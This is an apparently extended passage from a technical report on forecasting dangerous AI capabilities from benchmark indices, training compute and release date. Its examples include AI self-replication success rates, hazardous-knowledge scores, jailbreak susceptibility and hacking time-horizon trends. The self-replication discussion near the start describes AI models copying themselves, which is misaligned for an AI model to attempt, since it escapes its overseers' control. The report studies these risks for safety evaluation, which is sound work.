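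The paper is inconsistent about how many AI models succeeded at least once. The count is 11 in the abstract and main results but nine in later passages. Some passages also mention 30 AI models from eight families, while the full list has 32 from nine. Most likely, the researchers added the two DeepSeek models late, both succeeded, and the researchers did not update every total. If so, 11 is the right count. However, the two DeepSeek models are distillations built on Llama and Qwen models, so they add less evidence than two unrelated AI models would.

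Success rates had a correlation of 0.694 with average scores on LiveBench, a broad public benchmark, so a straight line accounts for about half of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.48). Some of the rest is chance, because an AI model with a true success rate of 50% typically scores about 16 percentage points above or below that in ten attempts. A straight line also fits poorly when two thirds of the AI models have a success rate of zero. The remaining variation could reflect differences in skills that LiveBench doesn't measure, such as recovering from errors on a command line.

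Scores on LiveBench's language and coding sections correlated slightly more strongly with success than the overall score did, at 0.709 and 0.695. These differences are too small to be meaningful, because with 32 AI models the 95% interval for the overall correlation runs from about 0.46 to 0.84. The time limits may have strengthened the relationship. AI models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours per attempt and smaller ones had 40 minutes, mainly because larger files take longer to copy. Any time left over after copying would have helped the larger AI models, which also tend to have higher general scores.

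Pan and colleagues saw no AI model with a LiveBench score below about 39 succeed at self-replication, and they describe the ability as emerging above that score. But with only ten attempts, a gradual rise in the success rate can look like a threshold. The table below uses invented data in which the odds of success grow smoothly with the general score.

| General score | True success rate | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
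|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 5% | 41% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| 40 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With ten attempts, most AI models that score 30 would appear unable to replicate, and most that score 40 would appear able. With 100 attempts, the apparent threshold for the same models would fall to between 20 and 30.

The data do limit how gradual the real curve can be. The 15 smallest AI models made 150 attempts in total and failed them all, so their average success rate was probably below 2%. Partial progress shows more about what happens at low scores. Pan and colleagues divided the task into milestones, such as transferring the files and starting the copied AI model. Llama 3.1 8B never completed the task, but on average it reached about a fifth as many milestones as Llama 3.3 70B.

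The sample included no models near the frontier, so the study cannot show how success changes with general scores at that level. It also isn't evidence that a score of 39 is safe for an AI model with better tools or more time.

### Hazardous knowledge

General scores tracked hazardous knowledge more closely than they tracked self-replication, at least among the AI models of 2024. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for 26 chat models from the first principal component of 12 benchmarks. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their results on the WMDP questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

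| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.875 | −0.911 |
| Chemistry | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | −0.860 | −0.857 |

The correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher number meant greater safety. An AI model that answered more hazardous questions correctly got a lower safety score. More capable AI models therefore tended to have more hazardous knowledge, and the correlations would be positive if correct answers raised the score.

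These correlations are about as strong as those for tests unrelated to weapons. The general score correlated at 0.777 with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at 0.888 with QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. In 2024, WMDP results were largely another measure of general capability, so an analyst could have predicted them well from the general score without running the test.

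A correlation is also stronger when the models vary widely in capability, and this sample ranged from Qwen1.5 0.5B to Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. If the spread in general capability were a quarter as large, with the same scatter around the line, a correlation of 0.875 would drop to 0.41. Someone comparing five similar frontier systems to find which has the most hazardous knowledge should therefore expect a general index to help much less than the 2024 figures suggest.

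General capability predicted less reliably whether safeguards would hold. Its correlations with resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, were between −0.28 and −0.43. More capable AI models were somewhat easier to jailbreak, but there were many exceptions.

### General or domain index

An index can seem to predict a danger test simply because it contains that test. The average of four unrelated tests with equal spreads has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. With 40 such tests, the correlation would be only 0.16. The ECI draws on about 40 benchmarks but accepts AI models with scores on just four, so a single hacking benchmark could strongly affect the index of an AI model with few results.

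The remedy is to recalculate the index without the danger test and its close variants. Ruan and colleagues did this when they dropped GSM8K from their table before predicting arithmetic. Whether to remove similar but separate tasks as well is a matter of judgement. A set of hacking exercises that is easy to run is an acceptable predictor of success in a simulated attack that is harder to run, as long as the results of the exercises are available first. But such a regression doesn't show that general capability produces hacking skill. The forecast may also be too confident if the same flaw, such as leaked answers, inflated both sets of scores.

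A domain index uses only tests from the field of concern. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, publishes a Bio Capabilities Index that applies the ECI's method to biology. The index appears on a dashboard that covers more than three years, nine AI companies and over a dozen measures. SecureBio runs its tests with identical configurations, which removes some of the differences in elicitation that make results from different sources hard to combine. SecureBio's announcement does not list the benchmarks in the index, so anyone who wants to use it to predict scores on a particular biology test first has to check whether the index includes that test.

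A domain index should measure something closer to the dangerous capability than a general index does, but it is usually noisier because it uses fewer results. Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks for its domain indices. Its mathematics and software indices reuse benchmarks from the general ECI, while its cybersecurity index adds others. All of them use the general index's scale, so an AI model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical AI model with a general index of 160.

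Because the general and domain indices share a scale, a regression can include both the general index and the difference between the two as predictors. Shrinking the differences toward zero keeps noisy ones from having too much influence. Suppose an AI model's biology index is 5 points above its general index, the difference has a standard error of 4, and true differences of this kind have a standard deviation of 3. The weight on the observed difference is 3² / (3² + 4²) = 0.36, so the best estimate is that the AI model is 1.8 points better at biology than its general index implies.

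### Perplexity as a yardstick

The choice of a general measure became a policy question in late 2026. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

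Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that an AI model gives to each correct next word in a text. If that mean is 10%, the perplexity is 10, and if it is 20%, the perplexity is 5. Lower values are better. Unlike the ECI, perplexity has a definite unit and does not depend on an assumed curve or on which benchmarks exist. It does depend on the choice of text and on how the AI model divides text into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both.

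Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model better at hacking or persuasion without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

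The persuasion experiments support Kaplan's concern about missing capabilities. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect, although they probably came from the same pre-training run. Perplexity would probably predict danger much as training compute does. It would follow the results of pre-training more closely, because it also reflects data quality, but an analyst would still need benchmark scores to see what post-training added.

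## Release date, and how the three predictors compare

Release date predicts capability only because other things that affect capability have improved over time, so it works best for AI models that received all of those improvements. An AI model finished in 2024 would be no more capable if its developer waited until 2026 to release it.

### What a date stands for

One of those improvements is growth in training compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who compared date with compute and benchmark scores as predictors, cite earlier work in which the compute of large training runs doubled about every nine months. Developers have also found better algorithms and done more post-training. Testers have become better at elicitation too, so an analyst can mistake better testing for better AI models, as with AISI's growing token budgets. Similarly, Epoch AI upgraded its tools and token limits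 in February 2026 for *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs to fix, and scores rose significantly for the AI models it retested.

A model's release date can be ambiguous. Pimpale and colleagues date the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo to November 2023, when the first version came out. That makes sense if the model's ability came mainly from pre-training, but not if it came from later post-training.

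Release date works well as a predictor for frontier models because the leading developers compete to combine the largest training runs with the newest methods. A small or cheap model gets the newer methods without the larger budget. Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same day in July 2024, and in tests by Pimpale and colleagues the three models fixed 1%, 12% and 16% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs. A forecast from date alone would have been the same for all three. Small models improve over time, but they lag behind larger ones. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, scored 17%, the same as Llama 2 7B from 14 months earlier. Qwen2.5 72B, released within days of Llama 3.2, scored 56%.

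Models released in the same month can differ just as much on tasks closer to dangerous capabilities. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives pass rates on seven machine-learning research tasks. Of the two models OpenAI released in August 2025, GPT-5 passed 38% of the time and the smaller gpt-oss-120b passed 12%. Among releases from November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 35% and Kimi K2 Thinking 5%. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* ranks Gemini 3 Pro first of 147 AI models on the ECI at its release, which makes it a frontier model, so release date can also miss large differences between frontier models.

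### Six routes to a forecast

Pimpale and colleagues tested six ways to forecast a benchmark score. Two use logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, to predict the score directly from either release date or log compute (adjusted for over-training). The other four have two steps, like the equations of Ruan and colleagues. They fit a straight line from date or compute to a measure of general capability, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to the score. The measure is either the first principal component of other benchmark scores or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose the better of two AI models' answers. A model's Elo rating depends on its wins and losses and on its opponents' ratings.

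The researchers wanted to forecast the best AI model at a given date, not the average one, so they fitted the straight line only to frontier models. A frontier model is one that no earlier model had beaten or, when the predictor is compute, one that no model with less compute had beaten. They fitted the second curve to all models, assuming that general capability translates into scores in the same way for all of them.

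Their data covered 38 open-weight AI models and six benchmarks. They imitated real forecasting with expanding-window backtesting. They sorted the AI models by release date into four groups of about equal size. Then they fitted the equations to the first group and predicted the second, fitted them to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They also left the benchmark they were predicting out of the principal component.

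The first backtest asked how well one known fact about an AI model predicts its benchmark scores. The typical error (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight) was 0.068 for the principal component, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for log compute and 0.146 for date, where 0.01 is one percentage point. Date did worst by a wide margin. The second backtest ran each complete route and counted errors only for frontier AI models:

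| Intermediate step | Starting from log compute | Starting from date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Here the best route starts from date.

The results are compatible because the two backtests covered different sets of AI models. The first included models of every size. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 72B share a release date but score 17% and 56% on MMLU-Pro, so an equation that uses only date has to predict the same score for both. The best such prediction, 36.5%, is wrong by almost 20 points for each. The two are easy to tell apart by their measured principal component. The second backtest leaves out models like Llama 3.2 1B, so date only has to predict how capable the leading models will be. The winning route still relies heavily on the principal component, but it predicts the component's value from date instead of measuring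 it, then converts that value into a score.

This is weaker evidence for date over compute than the table suggests. Without an intermediate step, compute did slightly better. The two columns also define the frontier differently, so their errors may be for different AI models, and each column covers only a few models. The 0.197 for compute and Elo is probably partly due to that small sample. Date does have the advantage of also reflecting better training methods, whereas a curve fitted to compute assumes that a given amount of compute will produce the same capability next year as it did last year.

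### Checking the January 2026 forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast performance on three harder tests for AI agents: SWE-bench Verified; Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions; and RE-Bench, which scores the starting code 0 and a human expert's solution 1. They predicted Elo from release date, then performance on each test from Elo, because developers no longer publish training compute for most frontier systems and many of these systems lack some of the benchmark scores. The newest AI model in their own tests dated from December 2024, so their forecasts for January 2026 looked about a year ahead, whereas some of the backtests had covered only two months.

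They made two forecasts where they could. The low-elicitation forecast used results from one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results on public leaderboards.

| Test | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
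| Cybench | Low | 55% | 55% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1.13 (Gemini 3 Pro) |

The high-elicitation results and the RE-Bench figure are the best scores at the end of 2025, as reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

The clearest miss is the low forecast for SWE-bench Verified. On one SWE-bench leaderboard, every model gets only a command line and a simple loop, which is even less help than Pimpale and colleagues gave. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8% and GPT-5.2 at 72.8%. That update came a few weeks after the forecast date, but Claude Opus 4.5 had been out since November, and *AI in 2025* had already reported 74% for both it and Gemini 3 Pro. The forecast was at least 20 points too low.

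The high forecast for the same test was 6 points too high, and changes in elicitation probably explain both errors. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. Both forecasts assumed that this gap of about 30 points would persist. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4 points more in Anthropic's set-up than on the simple-scaffold leaderboard, because developers had trained the AI model to do much of what a scaffold used to do. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found the same trend on a harder coding test, where a better scaffold added 25 points for GPT-5 but only 4 for GPT-5.4. The mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4 still gained 12 and 15 points, so a simple scaffold can make small AI models look further behind than they are.

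The forecasts also left out the rise of reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. Pimpale and colleagues warned of this, and some of them already thought the estimates too conservative, according to Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Better training probably explains more than longer thinking during the test does, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 80.9% with extended thinking off and 80.6% with it on.

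On Cybench, the high forecast was 16 points too low. The researchers had noted that few people had tried hard to elicit performance on this test, so even their high-elicitation data reflected little elicitation. The best score with their own scaffold was only 20%, so the curve had far to rise. The low forecast was probably much too low as well, because Anthropic measured 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 82% for Opus 4.5 in a set-up that was closer to simple than optimised, with one attempt per task, a code editor, a terminal and standard hacking tools. The low forecast does match the 55% for Sonnet 4.5 in TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense*, but this is probably a coincidence, since Sonnet 4.5 was no longer the best AI model by January.

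The RE-Bench comparison is the least reliable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests on five of the seven tasks, with 16 two-hour attempts at each and the best attempt counted for most tasks. Differences in scoring alone can be large, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a score of 0.51 in the data behind the forecast and 0.61 in Epoch AI's account. Progress was probably still faster than forecast, but not by the full 0.40.

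Using Elo as a predictor added further errors, because Arena users mostly judge answers, not performance on long tasks. GPT-4o mini had a slightly higher rating than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1274 against 1268), but it fixed 8% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs while Claude fixed 27%. A curve that predicts more bug fixing at higher Elo therefore can't fit both models.

People forecasting by judgement made some of the same mistakes. In a 421-person survey described by Epoch AI, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on Cybench, close to the high-elicitation forecasts. The median forecast for RE-Bench, 1.1, was much more accurate. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that a forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025 was also too high, as the best actual score was 74.5%.

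Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that AI models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation in January 2028. Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% with the simple scaffold by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months early, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the tasks have errors, so differences near the top mean little. For Cybench with high elicitation, Pimpale and colleagues' 95% range for reaching 90% ran from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6, released by mid-February 2026, scored 100% according to *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's results, but on only 35 of the 40 challenges. If it had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5% overall, so it may have reached 90% before the range began or fallen just short.

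### Compute and date together

All six routes start from either compute or release date. These rise together among frontier AI models, so it is hard to separate their contributions by putting both in one regression, a problem called collinearity. Either one alone accounts for more than 91% of the variation in frontier Elo ratings and principal components. When two predictors have a correlation of 0.95, the standard errors of their slopes are 3.2 times as large as they would be with no correlation.

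In an extreme, invented case, frontier compute grows by exactly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 2.5), and the logit of danger at the frontier rises by 1 a year. Every pair of slopes that satisfies 0.4 × compute slope + date slope = 1 then fits the past data equally well. Suppose today's frontier system has a logit of −1, which means a 27% chance of being dangerous. The table shows forecasts for two AI models released a year from now.

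| Slope per tenfold compute | Slope per year | Next frontier system | AI model with a tenth of its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 50% | 8% |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 22% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Collinearity between training compute and release date does not harm the forecast for the frontier system, as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. It does make the forecast for the smaller AI model nearly useless, and more frontier results of the same kind would not improve that forecast.

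Data in which compute and release date vary separately helps distinguish their effects. The leaderboard scores that Pimpale and colleagues published include two suitable pairs of Meta models, and the comparison here is a new calculation from those scores. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 8B came out a year apart and used almost the same training compute, about 8 × 10²³ and 7 × 10²³ FLOP. They scored 24% and 38% on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.1 70B came out on the same day as the 8B version, used almost nine times its compute, and scored 53%. For this developer and this test, a year of better data and methods raised the score about as much as nine times the compute did. Two pairs cannot establish a general rate, but they show that neither slope is zero.

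### Adding a benchmark score

Compute and release date affect dangerous capabilities mainly by making AI models more capable in general. Once the regression includes a general capability index, the index accounts for that part of their effect, so their slopes should shrink toward zero. Compute still matters because it raises general capability, but its slope now describes only how dangerous capabilities vary with compute among models with the same index score and release date. The date slope is likewise limited to models with the same index score and compute.

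| Slope | Held fixed | AI models it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Date | Same month, different training budgets |
| Date | Compute | Same budget, older and newer methods |
| Index | Compute and date | Same budget and month, different general capability |
| Compute | Date and index | Same month and general capability, different budgets |
| Date | Compute and index | Same budget and general capability, different months |

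A compute effect that remains in the fourth row could come from abilities that grow with size but that the benchmarks miss, such as knowledge of obscure hazardous facts. It could also mean that developers of small AI models trained toward the benchmarks, which made those models' index values too high. A negative slope would be harder to interpret because it would partly reflect differences in developers' efficiency. If two AI models have the same index and one used ten times the compute, its developer got less out of each operation.

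In the last row, a date effect could mean that newer post-training improves the dangerous skill more than it improves general scores. It could also mean that testers gave later AI models better tools, or that answers to the danger test had leaked into newer training data. An analyst cannot separate these explanations with the regression alone, but can check some of them, for example by retesting a few old AI models with the current tools.

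Because the index measures capability with error, compute also adds information about danger that the index misses. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 units of general capability, that each unit adds 1.5 to the logit of danger, and that compute affects danger only through capability. Among AI models with the same compute, true capability has a variance of 1, and the index measures it with an error variance of 0.25.

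| Predictors in the regression | Compute slope | Index slope |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 3.0 | – |
| Compute and an exact index | 0 | 1.5 |
| Compute and the noisy index | 0.6 | 1.2 |

With the noisy index, the best estimate of true capability puts a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 on the index and 0.2 on the prediction from compute. A fifth of the compute effect therefore remains, and an analyst could easily mistake it for a danger specific to large training runs.

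### Choosing a regression

For an AI model that nobody has tested yet, a two-stage model, such as the route from date through Elo, avoids most of these problems. The first stage predicts the general capability index from compute and date, using the many AI models that have an index. The second predicts danger from the index, using the few with results on the dangerous-capability evaluation. The forecast has to include the uncertainty of both stages. If the first stage's error has a standard deviation of 4 index points, and each point adds 0.15 to the logit, that error contributes a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logit scale. Combined with an individual spread of 0.8, the total is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0. Once someone measures the index, the first stage is no longer needed and the total falls to about 0.8. If a forecast fails, the analyst can also check whether the error came from the predicted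 index or from its link to danger.

This approach assumes that compute and date matter only through the index. The analyst can test this by adding date to the second stage and checking whether newer AI models consistently do better than their index predicts.

Comparisons within a model family are the best evidence for separating the effect of compute from that of release date. Models of different sizes released together, such as the three versions of Llama 3.1, share a date and most of their training method. A hierarchical model can combine data from many such families, but this requires testing the small AI models that testers of dangerous capabilities are often tempted to skip.

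A regularising prior keeps collinear slopes from taking extreme values with opposite signs. Suppose the prior treats compute and date alike after both are rescaled to the same spread. In the table of invented slopes, it would select the middle row, which gives the smaller AI model a 22% chance of being dangerous. But that figure would come from the prior, since all three rows fit the data equally well. The analyst should report that the data allow anything from 8% to 50%.

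## When the relationship changes over time

The hierarchical equations so far use the same intercept a and slope b for all AI models, regardless of release date. If the true values change, a curve that fitted last year's models well will be wrong for next year's, and testing more of last year's models will not fix it. Statisticians call this nonstationarity, or drift. Researchers have measured it on general benchmarks and, with less data, on hacking tasks.

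### Three kinds of drift

The central line of the statistical model was

logit pᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + fⱼ + uᵢ

where x is the predictor, f the family effect and u the individual effect. Drift can affect x, a or b.

The predictor values drift when new AI models have a higher x than old ones but a and b stay the same. According to Epoch AI, for example, the best ECI score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Even if an ECI score of 150 always meant the same degree of danger, more AI models would cross a danger threshold each year, so a base rate calculated from old results would be too low. The regression would still be right, but the analyst would be applying it to AI models with scores further and further from those of the models used to fit it.

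The intercept drifts when AI models with the same x become more dangerous over time. For example, if x is the logarithm of training compute and developers adopt a post-training method that adds the same amount to every AI model's logit of hacking success, the whole line moves up without changing slope.

If the new method helps large AI models more than small ones, the slope increases, so each tenfold increase in compute adds more to the logit than before. In the invented example below, x is the number of factors of ten above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the original curve has a = −1 and b = 1.5.

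| Training compute (FLOP) | Original curve | Intercept rises to 0 | Slope rises to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 27% | 50% | 27% |
| 10²⁵ | 62% | 82% | 82% |
| 10²⁶ | 88% | 95% | 98% |

New results at 10²⁵ FLOP would show that the old curve is too low, but not whether the intercept or the slope had changed, because either change gives 82% there. Results at 10²⁴ FLOP would distinguish the two, so testers who stop examining smaller AI models lose this information.

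Drift also depends on the predictor. Better post-training shifts the intercept of a curve based on compute. It also raises benchmark scores, so a curve based on a general capability index may not move. When the predictor is release date, the slope is the speed of progress, so any acceleration changes the slope.

### Compute curves on later AI models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether curves based on training compute stay accurate as new AI models come out. It used thousands of open-weight models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks.

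Zhang and colleagues fitted the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of AI models with the same compute do not exceed, rather than the average that most regressions estimate. This quantile is more useful for forecasting danger because it is closer to the score that good post-training can achieve with a given amount of compute. The fitting procedure penalises the curve about 49 times as heavily for lying below an AI model's score as for lying the same distance above it, which pushes the curve up toward the best results. They did not fit the highest score because a single outlier can determine it. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on the leaderboard's hardest mathematics questions, while the next best version of the same base model scored 8%. Leaked answers or overfitting to the benchmark could explain the gap, but the researchers did not check.

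Researchers divided the AI models into four periods: one ending in June 2024, then three successive quarters ending in March 2025. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. If the relationship had not changed, 98% of the later AI models would have scored at or below the earlier curve.

On four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, graduate-level science and two kinds of reasoning, no more than about 4% of the newer AI models beat the curve, compared with an intended 2%. More of them beat it on the mathematics benchmark, especially in the earliest comparison. The instruction-following benchmark had the same problem to a lesser degree.

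Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-shaped curve missed the intended share by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Including compute therefore improved the calibration, but much of the apparent stability arises because few AI models reach the top of the range in any quarter.

Zhang and colleagues scored each curve only on AI models whose training compute fell within the range that both periods covered. The leaderboard test therefore measures how the relationship changes over time within that range. It doesn't show whether the curve would hold for an AI model trained with ten times more compute than any before it, and it tests predictions only a few months ahead.

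In a further check over a longer period, the researchers ran the same benchmarks on about 2,400 open-weight AI models that were missing from the leaderboard, released from April 2024 to March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best new scores on most tasks, and mathematics was again the main exception. The mathematics scores improved mostly among AI models trained with a lot of compute and hardly improved among small ones, so the slope of the curve changed.

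Post-training probably explains why mathematics differs. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found the largest gains in mathematics and instruction-following, and much smaller gains on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, hazardous knowledge should change less over time at a given level of compute than skills that developers train directly. This is a guess, because none of the six benchmarks tests a dangerous capability.

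In a separate analysis, they replaced compute with the number of parameters and let the slope differ between early and late AI models.

| Benchmark | Effect of size, early | Effect of size, late | High-end score at 13 billion parameters, early | High-end score at 13 billion parameters, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.25 | 0.76 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.00 | 0.47 | 15% | 52% |

The relationship between model size and score drifts a great deal, even for MMLU-Pro. The likely reason is that developers now train AI models of a given size on far more text, so a model with 13 billion parameters takes more compute to train than it once did. The analysis also compares the two ends of the data set instead of neighbouring quarters. An analyst who uses size because compute figures are missing can expect more drift.

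### Falling compute requirements

A rising intercept means that developers need less compute to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues estimated how much less, using the abilities from their work on linking benchmarks. Their equation is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + quality

where k is a slope and quality is an intercept that rises as algorithms and data improve. They first estimated k within three families of Llama models, because members of a family share a training method and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. They then held k at that value and found that quality rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable AI models. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six a year.

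At that rate, an AI model trained with 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP next year would match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP this year. In the first section's invented table, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a 33% chance of being dangerous. After a year of such progress, a new model trained with the same compute would have a 67% chance.

The estimate is very uncertain. Across the three families, plausible values range from no improvement to a factor of 50, which would put the chance in the invented example between 33% and 91%. When Ho and colleagues used the AI models with the highest quality instead of the highest capability, they got a factor of nine, with a range from 3 to 40. Much of the spread comes from Llama 3.1, whose low k implies a factor of about 20, compared with 4 or 5 for the older families. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that result but found no good reason to exclude it.

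They also doubt that k is constant. They had too little data to tell whether compute requirements fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. Zhang and colleagues' mathematics results suggest that this doubt is justified, at least for some skills. If the slope is also rising, a single annual factor will overstate the danger from small AI models and understate the danger from large ones.

### Acceleration since reasoning models

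Progress measured against release date has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding test WeirdML V2. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted the following six months, using the same expanding-window backtesting as Pimpale and colleagues.

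On every measure except WeirdML V2, progress had accelerated since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on those measures. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the change may have been gradual. The label "reasoning" is also imprecise, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months.

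Epoch AI later updated the ECI comparison with data from 1 September 2026. The frontier had risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. When the first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. A regression with one intercept and one slope for release date would average over the jump and the faster growth, so its predictions would lag behind the frontier.

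WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives an AI model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models much for these conditions. Its results also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

Epoch AI warns that the measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reinforcement learning works well. Hacking is similar, since a program can verify that an attack succeeded. Forecasters should hesitate to apply the steeper slope to biological risk, because a program can't verify in the same way that a model has helped a novice through laboratory work.

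### Doubling times for hacking

AISI tracks AI models' hacking ability by their time horizon at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that frontier models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

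The November estimate of the doubling time, 8 months, was out of date within three months. The revision to 4.7 months makes a large difference to a forecast, because the horizon then grows by a factor of 5.9 over a year instead of 2.8.

AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable between AI models but probably makes the growth look slower than it is. The top of the scale also depends on only the six longest tasks, and AISI has timed human experts on few of them. Experts estimated the times for most of the suite.

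AISI checked whether any single AI model was driving the February trend by leaving each one out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend did not depend on one result. However, this check does not account for errors that affect every AI model, such as six long tasks that happen to be unusually easy. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than this range, and results from the next two AI models showed that the range was little guide to whether the trend would change again.

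Other groups have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, mentions an earlier estimate from June 2025 based on five benchmarks. AISI also calculated a rate for software tasks from METR's results.

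| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, hacking since 2019 | 9.8 | 2.3 times |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking since 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3 times |
| Peters, hacking, June 2025 | 5 | 5.3 times |
| AISI, hacking since late 2024 | 4.7 | 5.9 times |
| METR's results, software since late 2024 | 4.2 | 7.2 times |

The two Lyptus figures come from the same study and differ only in the starting year. A long period gives a steadier estimate, but it mixes the slow progress of 2019 to 2023 with what came later.

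The studies found similar rates of improvement but different time horizons. Peters estimated a 50% time horizon of 6 minutes for the best AI models of mid-2025, while Lyptus Research estimated about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026. Joining these two points implies a doubling time of under two months, far faster than either study found. The studies used different tasks and test conditions, and Peters gave each AI model only one attempt. Pooling such results requires a separate intercept for each study, because the change of test would otherwise look like progress.

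Elicitation can have a similar effect within one study. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's token budget from two million to ten million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate found in the study.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The newest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

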